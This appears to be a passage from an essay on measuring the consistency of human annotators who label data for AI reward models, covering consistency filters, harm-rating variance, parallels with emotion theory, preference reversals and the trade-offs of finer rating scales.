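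Some flips would occur with any smaller group of annotators, particularly because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests. A random half of the annotators would be a better baseline.

The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem. It doesn't use repeated questions. For each annotator and each theme, such as child safety, it is

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of her ratings

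Suppose a theme has five requests that range from harmless to dangerous. One annotator rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another rates them all 90. If their ratings vary about equally across the whole dataset, the first annotator gets a score near 1, which counts as no better than random, and the second gets a perfect 0. The filter would keep the annotator who treats the whole topic as dangerous and remove the one who distinguishes between requests.

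The "consistent" half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, perhaps only because people who condemn whole topics give higher ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues instead interpret the gap as evidence that unstable judgments bias the labels towards permissiveness.

Even a filter based on repeated questions could remove the wrong people. An annotator who picks the warm letter on Monday and the accurate one on Thursday may have noticed the merits of both, while someone who never read the leave clause picks the warm one every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who prefers A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth recording, and that strict thresholds can discard valid answers. They suggest giving unreliable labels less weight as an alternative to excluding them, and say it is unknown whether either method improves a reward model.

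Li and colleagues found that disagreement in their data was partly systematic, and that safety models predicted people's ratings better when adapted to individuals. A developer who removed raters for being unusual would lose that information.

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items adds about 5% to the cost of annotation. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to identify someone who answers at random but not to rank everyone else. An annotator who gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeated items could have a true consistency rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

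### How far the parallel with emotion goes

Constructionists make a similar claim about emotions, and in both cases the researcher's question can influence what people construct. People are more likely to see anger in a scowl when they are given a list of six emotion words, and more likely to think about a bet's prize when they are asked to price the bet.

Barrett's theory is about how the brain produces emotions all the time, whether or not anyone asks about them. A grieving woman feels something, and her body is reacting, before a researcher hands her a form. An annotator, however, may have no preference between two emails until someone asks her to compare them.

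Only some conflicting answers are contradictions. Someone who picks "sadness" from one list and "disappointment" from another hasn't contradicted herself, because both words can fit. But someone who prefers a safe bet to a long shot, yet values the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6, has inconsistent preferences. A trader could sell her the long shot for $6, swap it for the safe bet, buy the safe bet back for $4, and repeat the cycle, making $2 each time.

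Some of what annotators judge is fact and doesn't depend on their preferences. For example, if two email replies disagree about how much paid leave a contract allows, the contract settles which is correct, whichever reply annotators prefer. If it allows three days, the reply that says three is correct. When annotators keep changing their minds about this kind of question, they need the contract and time to read it, and a theory of preference isn't relevant.

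### When a finer scale records more

Whether more steps would help depends first on how much an annotator's ratings of the same reply vary. Suppose she rates replies from 0 to 100. Replacing a slider with five equal steps, each 20 points wide, adds rounding error with a variance of about 20²/12, or 33. If her ratings of the same reply have a standard deviation of 3, the five-step scale raises the total error variance from 9 to 42. If the standard deviation is 15, the total rises only from 225 to 258. The slider therefore records a consistent annotator's judgment much more accurately, but most of the extra detail it records from an inconsistent one is noise.

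The PluriHarms ratings suggest that consistency varies a great deal between annotators or between the items they rate. 70.8% of pairs of ratings fell within 15 points of each other, and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. If errors followed a normal curve, only about 3.5% would be that far apart. A slider may therefore be worthwhile for many of these judgments and nearly useless for others, and repeating a few items would help a developer tell them apart. For annotators with no opinion, an option to say so would be more informative than extra steps on the scale.

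Steady answers are not enough, however. The student who priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550 points was using a very fine scale and consistently valued it above the other bet, yet he chose the other bet every time. A developer who finds this pattern in an annotator's ratings and comparisons has to decide which question better matches the reward model's purpose. Users usually see one reply at a time, which favors separate ratings, but the woman in the letter example will suffer the consequences of a mistake that is easier to notice in a comparison. A finer scale for either question would only measure the answer to that question more precisely.
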